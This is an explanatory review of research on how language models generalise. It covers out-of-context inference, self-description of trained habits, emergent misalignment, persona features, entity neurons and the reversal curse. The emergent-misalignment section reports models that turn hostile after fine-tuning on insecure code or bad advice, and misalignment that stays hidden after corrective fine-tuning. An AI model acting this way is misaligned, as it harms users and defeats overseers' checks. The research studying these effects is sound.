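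In the function task, the training examples gave inputs and outputs for 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless names. One function divided its input by three and rounded down, so it turned 19 into 6. The models could write definitions for most of the simple functions and could work backwards from an output to the input, which no example had shown them. They were only slightly able to combine functions. With functions they had not practised combining, they beat the baseline by 6 per cent when applying one function to the output of another and by 20 per cent when adding or subtracting two outputs.

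Success also varied in ways that are hard to explain. The models defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65 per cent of the time but showed no sign of identifying *x* + 5, often answering *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead. In a separate run they did well on *x* + 883. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the functions' random names, the other functions in the same run or noise could be responsible.

The model can attach its conclusion to a name such as "City 50337." To test whether it needs a name, the researchers trained models on the outputs of two unnamed functions from a list of five, then asked the models to identify the two. The models did poorly, though better than the baseline.

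GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave both models. On three of them, it did no better at the training task itself, so its advantage lay in drawing and using the conclusion. The researchers still call the ability unreliable, and they thought 2024 models were unlikely to piece together anything as complex as a dangerous fact from ordinary text. Both models are now old, and GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 is a reason not to assume the same of newer models.

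### Models that describe their own habits

A model can also infer an unstated fact about itself. In *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices, such as a 50 per cent chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. The researchers asked the models to describe themselves only after training, and the models described themselves as risk-seeking.

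Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They asked the model, for example, whether it preferred risk or safety, and how risk-seeking it was on a scale from 0 to 100. All its answers to questions held back from training matched the habit it had learned. They also trained a model from the Qwen family to write insecure code, and it described its code accurately 85 per cent of the time.

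They obtained these results with about the smallest change that fine-tuning can make. A common way to fine-tune a model is to freeze its parameters and train a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. In its simplest form, the adapter changes the output of one component by

change = α (*a* · *x*) *b*

where *x* is the component's input, *a* and *b* are lists of numbers that training adjusts, and α is a fixed scale. The input affects only the size of the change, which always lies along the single direction *b*. Bozoukov and colleagues then removed even that flexibility by adding one fixed vector to the activations, whatever the text. The risk-trained model's answers still all matched its habit, and the figure for insecure code was 76 or 87 per cent, depending on how they had obtained the vector.

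This suggests a modest reading of what the researchers call "behavioural self-awareness". If training strengthens a general pattern for risk, the model will choose more gambles and be more likely to answer "risk" to a question about itself, without having to examine its own choices. It has still gone beyond its training data, because it has learned a general trait from particular gambles and can describe that trait.

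The researchers also did not find a general ability in the model to report on itself. The vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common. When the researchers used the vector from one task in the other, only 10 to 22 per cent of answers counted as accurate self-descriptions.

### Choosing among known explanations

Induction draws a conclusion from many cases, while abduction starts from an observation and picks the explanation that fits it best, often from explanations already known. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested whether a model can perform abduction using explanations that appeared only in its training data.

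They used three fictional chatbots, the first two borrowed from Berglund and colleagues (2023) and the third their own. Pangolin answers in German whatever the question's language, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 300 questions and answers about each chatbot, which described its habit without giving any examples. Then they showed the model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German, and asked its name.

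GPT-4o answered "Pangolin" at least 84 per cent of the time. It gave that name 49 per cent of the time with no earlier conversation, so the German replies account for only part of the score. Replies full of vowels made GPT-4o less likely to call itself Axolotl, and it did not identify Albatross. The smaller GPT-4o mini identified none of the three. Only one of the six combinations of chatbot and model succeeded, which shows that this kind of inference is possible but not that it is dependable.

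In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues put the examples in the training data instead of the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a rising share of words beginning with vowels. A model that had already learned the description of Axolotl began 50 per cent of its words with vowels after four rounds, while a model that hadn't learned it took all seven. Knowing the description evidently made the habit easier to learn. It is less clear that the model identified itself as Axolotl during training, because its use of that name peaked after two rounds and then declined.

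Imran and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The model might first infer a description ("answers in German") and then look up the matching name, which would be a form of latent two-hop reasoning. Or training on the descriptions might have linked the name to the habit, so that German text directly makes "Pangolin" a more likely answer. Asking which chatbot would *not* have written the replies could help distinguish the two, since a direct link would produce the wrong answer.

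### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues reported a much broader effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, such models fantasised about world domination or chose Hitler as an ideal dinner guest.

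Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means at odds with human values and "emergent" means that nobody trained the model for the wider behaviour. In the usual test, a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes nonsense. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions they had selected and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The 6 per cent figure is the better guide to how widespread the change was.

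The most informative control used the same flawed code but changed the requests, so that users asked for it as material for a security course. Models trained on this version showed far less of the broad misalignment, so the flawed code cannot be the whole cause. The changed requests implied a different kind of assistant, one that helps students by giving them the flawed code they asked for rather than slipping it to unsuspecting users.

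In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on four models, with secure code as the control. The table shows the average alignment score on the eight selected questions, where higher is better.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
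| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The effect of insecure code is large in all four, although secure code also lowered the scores of the two Qwen models.

The teaching control has worked less well in a smaller model. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on ordinary insecure code, between 1.8 and 5.2 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with between 4.5 and 8.0 per cent when the same code was presented as being for teaching. The first training step did push the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code was not for teaching, as expected, but this difference was no longer visible in its answers by the end of training.

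### Personas

One explanation is that the model performs a kind of abduction, inferring from a text what sort of character is speaking. Internet text comes from many kinds of speakers, and representing the speaker's character helps the model predict it. When developers fine-tune the model on bad advice, training strengthens its existing pattern for a malicious or reckless character, because this makes the bad advice more probable and so reduces the prediction penalty. The same pattern affects answers on every other subject, so the misbehaviour spreads.

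Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a pattern (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They first showed that fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and each set had this effect, while correct answers to the same questions did not.

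They then used a sparse autoencoder to split GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, and compared each feature's activity before and after the harmful fine-tuning. From the thousand whose activity rose most, they picked the ten that had the strongest effect on misalignment when added to the original model. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several of the others responded to sarcasm.

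Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the misaligned behaviour. The rise in the feature's activity also distinguished every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. When only 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the feature was already more active, although the model gave no misaligned answers in the test.

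Further evidence came from reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and receives only a score for each. Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. A score carries very little information, so the wider behaviour must largely have come from something the model had already learned. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

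In OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, researchers looked for features that had become less active after harmful fine-tuning. The feature whose activity fell most seemed to represent the helpful assistant. Restoring its activity brought the misalignment score below 1 per cent. Harmful fine-tuning therefore weakens one character as well as strengthening another.

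Wang and colleagues chose their features by comparing the original model with models that were already misaligned. Nadaf set a harder test by identifying the persona pattern before any harmful training. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. These differences pointed in much the same directions across four unrelated subjects.

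Nadaf then removed those directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing an equal number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, raised the share from zero to as much as 45.4 per cent.

This is strong evidence that the pattern exists in advance and can produce the behaviour. The removal result is harder to interpret, because the model also stopped giving bad advice on the subject it was being trained on. Perhaps it could no longer represent a bad adviser of any kind, in which case it never learned the narrow behaviour that was supposed to generalise. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment, so other parts of the model may help sustain it.

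### Rival explanations

Fine-tuning can also erase what a model learned earlier, including how to refuse harmful requests, so a misaligned model might just be behaving as it did before it learned to refuse. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some support for this. They fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, and even the answers with the most votes caused some broad misalignment, though the least popular ones caused more.

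But forgetting cannot explain most of the effect. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training to forget. Training on wrong advice misaligned it about as much as it did the ordinary version. In the tests by Costa and Vicente, training on secure code would also have caused forgetting, yet it did far less damage than training on insecure code. The drop in the Qwen models' scores after training on secure code may be a fair measure of forgetting's contribution there.

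In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account more directly. They argue that harmful training affects a model's answers more when the questions are closer to the training data. They averaged each original model's activations over the training prompts and measured how far the activations for each of 822 new questions lay from that average. After fine-tuning, closer questions tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that a closer question always got a more harmful answer. The original models showed almost no such relation.

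The form of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions produced less misalignment in every comparison, 52.5 per cent less on average. That fits their account, since most test questions look more like requests for advice than programming tasks.

They also found that models trained on different kinds of data do not always share a direction for misalignment. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, bad medical and bad financial advice produced similar directions, but the direction produced by insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. Subtracting the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, while subtracting the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3 per cent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports partial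 sharing among attention heads. At three locations that separately trained models had in common, activations from one model could partly replace those from another.

These findings rule out a single switch that turns a model evil on every subject. They are consistent with a weaker persona account, in which training strengthens one of several related characters and questions that resemble the training data bring it out more readily. Li and colleagues object that models instructed to act evil show no consistent relation between distance and harmfulness. But the correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across the four models they tested this way, and an instruction in the prompt may work differently from a change in the parameters.

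Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They asked models to answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing each of 100 roles. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale was 19 per cent before this training, 48 per cent after training on secure code and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly in the same role, though training on secure code caused much of the same loss. Their scores on a general knowledge test did not clearly fall, so the damage was fairly specific. A model could both lose this ability and shift towards a darker character.

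A model that could learn to give bad advice on one subject only may instead adopt a bad character in general. Soligo and colleagues (2026), whose work *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises, argue that this happens because the general solution achieves a lower prediction penalty and is more stable. Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying how fast the model learned at different stages of training, but found no version that learned the bad financial advice equally well while behaving clearly better elsewhere.

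The effect may depend on rather artificial training data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm in four openly available models. Strengthening one of these features could raise misalignment to as much as 62 per cent. Fine-tuning on human-written documents connected with the features did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on the same content did. The forum answers that Zhang and colleagues used were human-written and did have an effect, perhaps because they too were answers to questions.

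Fine-tuning a misaligned model on harmless examples can hide emergent misalignment without removing it. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned GPT-4o on just 120 examples of secure code, and misaligned answers almost vanished. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, although it was unrelated to the original training. But later work described in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) found that models repaired this way passed general tests and still gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the harmful training data.

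## Recognising a person

A persona such as the reckless adviser is a type of character that many speakers fit, but the concept of a particular person applies to only one individual. Documents refer to Barack Obama as "Obama", "President Obama" and "the 44th president", and no single document contains all the information about him in the training text. To use what it has learned about him, a model must link these mentions, even when they have few words in common, and distinguish him from Michelle Obama, who shares his surname.

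### From a name to a fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the usual account of how a model completes a sentence such as "Barack Obama was born in". The model receives the name in at least two pieces, "Barack" and "Obama". Less common names break into more pieces, so the sprinter Pietro Mennea's name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

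The early layers combine the pieces of the name at "Obama", the first position where the whole name is available. MLPs then add information associated with the man to the activation there. This position has no access to the later words "was born in", which determine the attribute needed, so the model has to gather many attributes. Meanwhile, information that the sentence needs a birthplace moves from the earlier words to the last token, "in". In the upper layers, attention heads at "in" use this information to extract "Hawaii" from the activation at "Obama".

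Geva and colleagues tested this account on GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, using about 1,200 sentences for each model that it completed correctly. They blocked the last token from attending to the name across a band of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the rest of the sentence lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the greatest effect in earlier layers. Information about which kind of fact is required therefore reaches the last token before information about the person does.

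To find out what information a model held at a subject's name, researchers converted the activation there into token probabilities and compared the 50 most likely tokens with Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. In the upper layers, nearly half of these tokens appeared in the paragraphs. For the American football player Joe Montana, the matching tokens included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut the share of matching tokens by about 88 per cent, while switching off the attention heads cut it by less than 30 per cent.

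The models accumulate a set of associations at the name, and some of them are wrong. The tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The right answer is usually far down the list, at about thousandth place on average, so the attention heads have to do more than copy the strongest association. In 68 per cent of the sentences, the attention output in at least one layer ranked the model's final answer above every other token. The remaining sentences need another explanation, and the experiment did not cover sentences that the models got wrong.

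*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found a similar circuit in two newer models from Google's Gemma 2 family. Early attention heads merge a name into its last token, and later heads extract the attribute.

### Neurons for individual people

If the early layers assemble a representation of a person at a single position, one neuron there might respond to that person alone. Neuroscientists have long debated whether the brain contains "grandmother cells", each of which responds to one familiar person. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, April 2026) searched for similar neurons in language models and called them entity cells, where an entity is any particular person, place or thing.

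They took 200 well-known entities and gave the models prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama". At the last token of the name, they measured how far each MLP neuron's activation departed from its usual level on unrelated text. Calling that standardised departure *z*, they ranked the neurons by

stability = (mean of *z*)² ÷ (standard deviation of *z*)

A neuron with a mean of 10 would score 50 if its standard deviation were 2, but 20 if it were 5. The measure thus favours neurons that respond strongly to prompts about the person, whatever the question.

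In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the top neuron for Obama was number 10941 in layer 2. The top neurons for 99 per cent of the entities were in the first six of the model's 28 layers, which fits the account by Geva and colleagues. Most misspellings of Obama's name had the same top neuron as the correct spelling. The top neuron for Paris also stayed the same when the researchers wrote the city's name in other scripts, so these neurons respond to more than one particular spelling.

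To test whether the model used the Obama neuron, the researchers multiplied its activation by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump fell only to 0.996. The model could still continue the prompt fluently.

They then ran the same test on all 200 entities. A neuron counted as trustworthy if suppressing it caused a substantial loss specific to its entity without disrupting the model in general. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed, including 26 of the 48 for people, a category that also contains gods and legendary figures. Besides those for Obama and Trump, the neurons that passed included those for Abraham Lincoln, Thomas Jefferson, Michael Jackson, Queen Victoria and the wrestler Chris Jericho. Fame does not explain the difference, because the researchers found no trustworthy neuron for George Washington, James Madison, George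 W. Bush, Elizabeth II, Mark Twain, Muhammad Ali or Johann Sebastian Bach.

A second intervention did the reverse. The researchers replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X the average activation of many entities. They then set the neuron for the entity in question, such as Obama, to a value based on its activity when that entity's name was present. They tested this on 109 questions about various entities, using only questions the model could answer when it saw the name. With the right neuron activated, the correct answer was among the five most likely next tokens 63 per cent of the time. With another entity's neuron, or with the average activation alone, the figure was 1.8 per cent. The result is somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity and kept the best.

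Some of these neurons are linked to more than one entity. One ranked highest for both Troy and Helen of Troy, and another for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. Perhaps these neurons respond to a word the names share or to a group of related things.

The larger problem is that the finding does not carry over well to other families of models, as the table shows.

| Model | Neurons that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Of these, neurons that also passed the activation test |
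|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Even in OLMo, which did best after Qwen, suppressing one entity's neuron also affected the comparison entity. The search could also have missed groups of neurons that represent a person together, because it ranked neurons one at a time.

### Many mentions, one person

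A model could instead represent Obama as a pattern spread over the whole activation. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tested this by checking whether mentions of the same entity produce similar activations. Five models, including Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, read every sentence twice. The activations came from the second reading, so that the activation for a name at the start of a sentence could also reflect the words after it.

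Their score combines two measures. Suppose a collection of text contains ten mentions of Barack Obama, and the cluster around their average activation contains eight of them along with four mentions of Michelle Obama. The cluster's purity, which corresponds to precision, is 8/12, or 0.67. Its inverse purity, which corresponds to recall, is 8/10, or 0.8. The combined score is

2 × 0.67 × 0.8 ÷ (0.67 + 0.8) ≈ 0.73

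where 1 would mean that the cluster contained every mention of Barack Obama and nothing else.

The models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 overall when one name could refer to several entities, and between 0.66 and 0.8 when one entity had several names. Much of this processing happens in the early layers. Before the first layer of Llama-2 7B, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together, but by layer 8 they had separated. Llama-2 7B scored only about 0.5 when an entity's names were very different, as with the Spanish basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés.

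The researchers compressed Llama-2 7B's activations from 4,096 dimensions to 20 and still got a score of 0.90. Twenty dimensions are far too few to give each entity its own, so entities must share them in different combinations. However, the compression method chose the dimensions that best separated the labelled entities. Like a probe, it can show that the information is available but can't show that the model uses it.

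An entity neuron and a spread-out pattern can coexist. One neuron in layer 2 can change the whole activation, and Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as access points to information distributed elsewhere. But few neurons passed both of Yona's tests in close relatives of the Llama and Mistral models that Sakata and colleagues tested. Those models can evidently tell entities apart without relying on a single neuron for each.

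Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested how much of a name a model can recover from one activation. They took the activation at the name's last token and inserted it into an otherwise empty prompt, along with a vector trained to make the model write the name out. To recover "Mandelbrot", for example, the model might have only the activation at the final "t". The best models reproduced up to 65 per cent of names exactly. The best model reproduced only 9 per cent of random three-token sequences, so the ability is not a general memory for recent tokens.

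A name's frequency in a large collection of training text mattered more than its length in tokens, which suggests that a model learns to treat a familiar name as a unit. But the unit is incomplete, since one model's score rose from 64 to 93 per cent when Morand and colleagues also supplied the original text. A model can look up a name's spelling in the preceding text, so it has little need to store the whole name in one activation.

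At least some models also represent people in a way that doesn't depend on language. In the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found features for entities such as the chemist Rosalind Franklin. These features were active on names and descriptions in many languages, and on images.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Some prompts will also name people a model has learned nothing about. If the model goes through the same steps, the last token of the name will contain few useful attributes, and the later heads may extract something false. To answer reliably, the model needs some signal of whether it has learned anything about the person.

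Ferrando and colleagues found such a signal in Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active on one group but not the other across all four types. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers. One was active on known entities such as "Michael Jordan", "LeBron James" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on unknown ones such as "Michael Joordan", the invented player "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine".

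When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also declined to answer about a well-known basketball player. Removing this feature's direction from the model's parameters made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model invent details about Wilson Brown when it would otherwise have declined to answer. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version.

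The features also affect the last step in the account by Geva and colleagues. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the later attention heads attend less to the name, even for known entities, while strengthening the known-entity feature made them attend more. The researchers found both features in the base model, before it was fine-tuned to decline questions, so that training probably used a signal the model already had.

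Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, a circuit is active that leads the model to decline to answer and say it has too little information. When a question mentions Michael Jordan, features for known entities inhibit this circuit, and the model answers. When the question is about the unknown "Michael Batkin", the circuit stays active and the model declines. Artificially activating the "known answer" features could make the model assert that Batkin plays chess.

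A half-familiar name can produce the same mistake without any intervention. The name may have appeared in the training data often enough to activate the known-entity features, even though the model learned almost nothing else about the person. Because these features depend on whether the name is familiar, they switch off the default refusal even when the model hasn't learned the particular fact needed for a reliable answer. The model then produces a plausible falsehood. Lindsey and colleagues give the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as an example of such a name.

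### The reversal curse

Even when a model knows a person well, it may be able to recall a fact from the person's name but not the name from the fact. A human who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a language model trained on the same statement often can't answer that question.

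"The Reversal Curse" fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time", with 30 wordings of each fact. When the name came first in training, the largest model gave the description from the name 50 per cent of the time but never gave the name from the description. Given the description, the right name was no more probable than a random one, so there was no sign of partial learning. When the description came first in training, the model gave the name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time and the description from the name 0.1 per cent of the time. Adding other facts in both orders to the training data did not help.

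GPT-4 showed a similar imbalance with real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but failed to name him as her son. This comparison is less reliable than the one with invented people, because the researchers asked the reverse question only about parents whom GPT-4 had already named, and privacy training may have made the model less likely to answer. But Meta's Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

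GPT-4 can reverse a fact that appears in its prompt, so the model has the necessary logic. The tests are also fair in that they require only valid conclusions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) stresses that swapping the two halves of a sentence does not always give a valid reverse. For example, knowing that "Obama is a lawyer" does not identify which lawyer someone means. But "parent of" has an inverse, "child of", so a person who knows one relation can infer the other.

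The problem rarely shows with someone as famous as Obama, because text about him gives the important facts in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the problem persists even with trillions of training tokens because word frequencies are so uneven. A few facts appear very often, but most are rare and may appear in only one order. The team improved results by also training models on text with the word order reversed but the names left intact.

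Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, explain mathematically how the curse arises in a one-layer transformer. The model stores the links between names in a table of numbers. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" strengthens the link from Alice to Bob, but answering "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on the link from Bob to Alice, which is a separate entry. Training leaves that entry equal to those linking Bob to the other possible wives, so the model does not favour Alice.

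They also found a surprising remedy, which is to add statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These contain no information about who is married to whom, but they change which table training produces. Among tables that fit the data, training tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that is lower when the columns resemble one another. A simplified case with a single couple shows the effect:

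| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Output: Alice | *a* | *x* |
| Output: Bob | 1 | *a* |

The 1 is the link that the model learned, and *x* is the reverse link. Without the extra statements, *a* is 0 and the norm is 1 + |*x*|, which is smallest when *x* = 0. The reverse link never forms. With them, *a* is 1, and for *x* between 0 and 1 the norm is

√(*x*² − 2*x* + 5)

which is smallest when *x* = 1. The simplest table now includes the reverse link, although no training statement contained it. In a real model with a billion parameters, the extra statements raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to 50 per cent.

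### How far the curse persists

Ordinary training still produces the reversal curse. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (April 2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry trained models on facts stated in one direction and found that accuracy remained near zero in the reverse direction, even though the training data gave many other facts in both directions. The models they fine-tuned included the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

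Accuracy rose when training hid parts of a statement and required the model to fill them in. On invented celebrities, Gemma reached 45 per cent with this method. BERT, an older kind of model that can use the words on both sides of a gap, reached 86 per cent. But accuracy fell back to zero if training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for, and so never trained the models to predict it.

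Inside the successful models, the activations for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. A simple classifier also found no consistent shift from one to the other that distinguished these pairs from other pairs of facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store two separate entries rather than one fact usable in either direction. Their classifier could detect only linear relations, so a nonlinear link remains possible.

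Large commercial models do much better. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked that a model had stored a fact by giving it the passage leading up to that fact, then asked about the fact in both directions. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9 per cent of direct questions and 74 per cent of reversed ones. All but one of the other models also did worse on reversed questions. When GPT-5 could reason first, its gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

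These results are consistent with the near-zero scores. A model's training text may well contain a Wikipedia fact in both orders, whereas the experiments with controlled training data ensure that each fact appears in only one. The newer models may therefore have improved partly because their training text contained more facts in both orders.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that the models link a fact in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse. Their main evidence is that the gap between directions disappears in multiple-choice questions. Asked which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club, a model may fail to produce "Oasis" but recognise it in a list. However, the list may instead help because it lets the model start from "Oasis" and recall where the band first played, which is the direction it learned. Written reasoning could help in the same way, by letting the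 model suggest a name and then check the facts it has stored under that name.

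## Forming an abstract idea

A name helps a model link the mentions of a person, but the examples of an abstract idea have no similar link. "Hot" and "cold" are opposites, and so are "early" and "late", though the two pairs have no words in common. An insult and a veiled threat can both be toxic without resembling each other. The idea of justice is even harder to form, because people disagree about what counts as an example.

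A memorised list of opposites would not help a model find the opposite of a word missing from the list. Researchers therefore look for an internal pattern, usually a direction in the activations, that recurs across examples that look different.

### Concepts as directions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent high-level concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three claims that researchers have made under this name. The first is that when pairs of words differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", the vector from one word to the other points in the same direction for each pair. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the output without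 changing other concepts.

A small example shows how these claims fit together. A model has a vector γ for every word it can produce. It gives each word a probability proportional to *e*<sup>λ·γ</sup>, where λ is the final activation and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the vectors have only two entries:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (1, 2) | queen (2, 2) |
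| French | roi (1, 3) | reine (2, 3) |

The difference between "queen" and "king" is (1, 0), and so is the difference between "reine" and "roi". The odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore *e* raised to the first entry of λ. If λ is (−1, −2), those odds are *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or about 0.37. Adding (2, 0) to λ raises them to *e*<sup>1</sup>, or about 2.7, while the odds of "roi" against "king" stay at *e*<sup>−2</sup>, or about 0.14. The same direction separates the male and female words in both languages, can be used to measure how likely a female word is, and can be added to λ to change the monarch's sex without changing the language.

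Training does not fix the angles between directions in a real model, because stretching all the word vectors and making the reverse change to the activations would leave every prediction the same. Park and colleagues therefore choose a way of measuring angles that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, as sex and language can. To calculate it, they assume that knowing a randomly chosen vocabulary word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Other choices are possible, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

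*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the hypothesis's requirement that features add up as directions in the activations from its requirement that a linear readout can recover them. Even if a model must meet both, the number of features it can store grows exponentially with its number of neurons.

Researchers have used probes to find directions for some abstract ideas. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work by Marks and Tegmark in which a linear probe distinguished true statements from false ones across many topics. Like any probe result, this does not by itself show that the model uses the direction.

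### Animal, mammal and dog

Word pairs such as "king" and "queen" can define the concept of sex, but "animal" has no natural counterpart. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) instead defines such a concept by the set of words it covers. "Mammal" comes under "animal" because every word for a mammal is also a word for an animal.

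If a vector represents "animal" and nothing else, adding it should make animal words more likely without favouring mammals over birds. Every animal word must then have the same dot product with the vector, so that "cat" is exactly as much an animal as "dog", and all other words must have a dot product of zero. From this, Park and colleagues prove that the vector for "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "animal". For example, the vectors could be

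animal = (2, 0, 0), mammal = (2, 1, 0), dog = (2, 1, 1)

Going from "animal" to "mammal" adds (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to "animal", and going from "mammal" to "dog" adds (0, 0, 1), which is perpendicular to "mammal". Each more specific concept is the general one plus a refinement in a new direction. Alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish form the corners of a solid shape.

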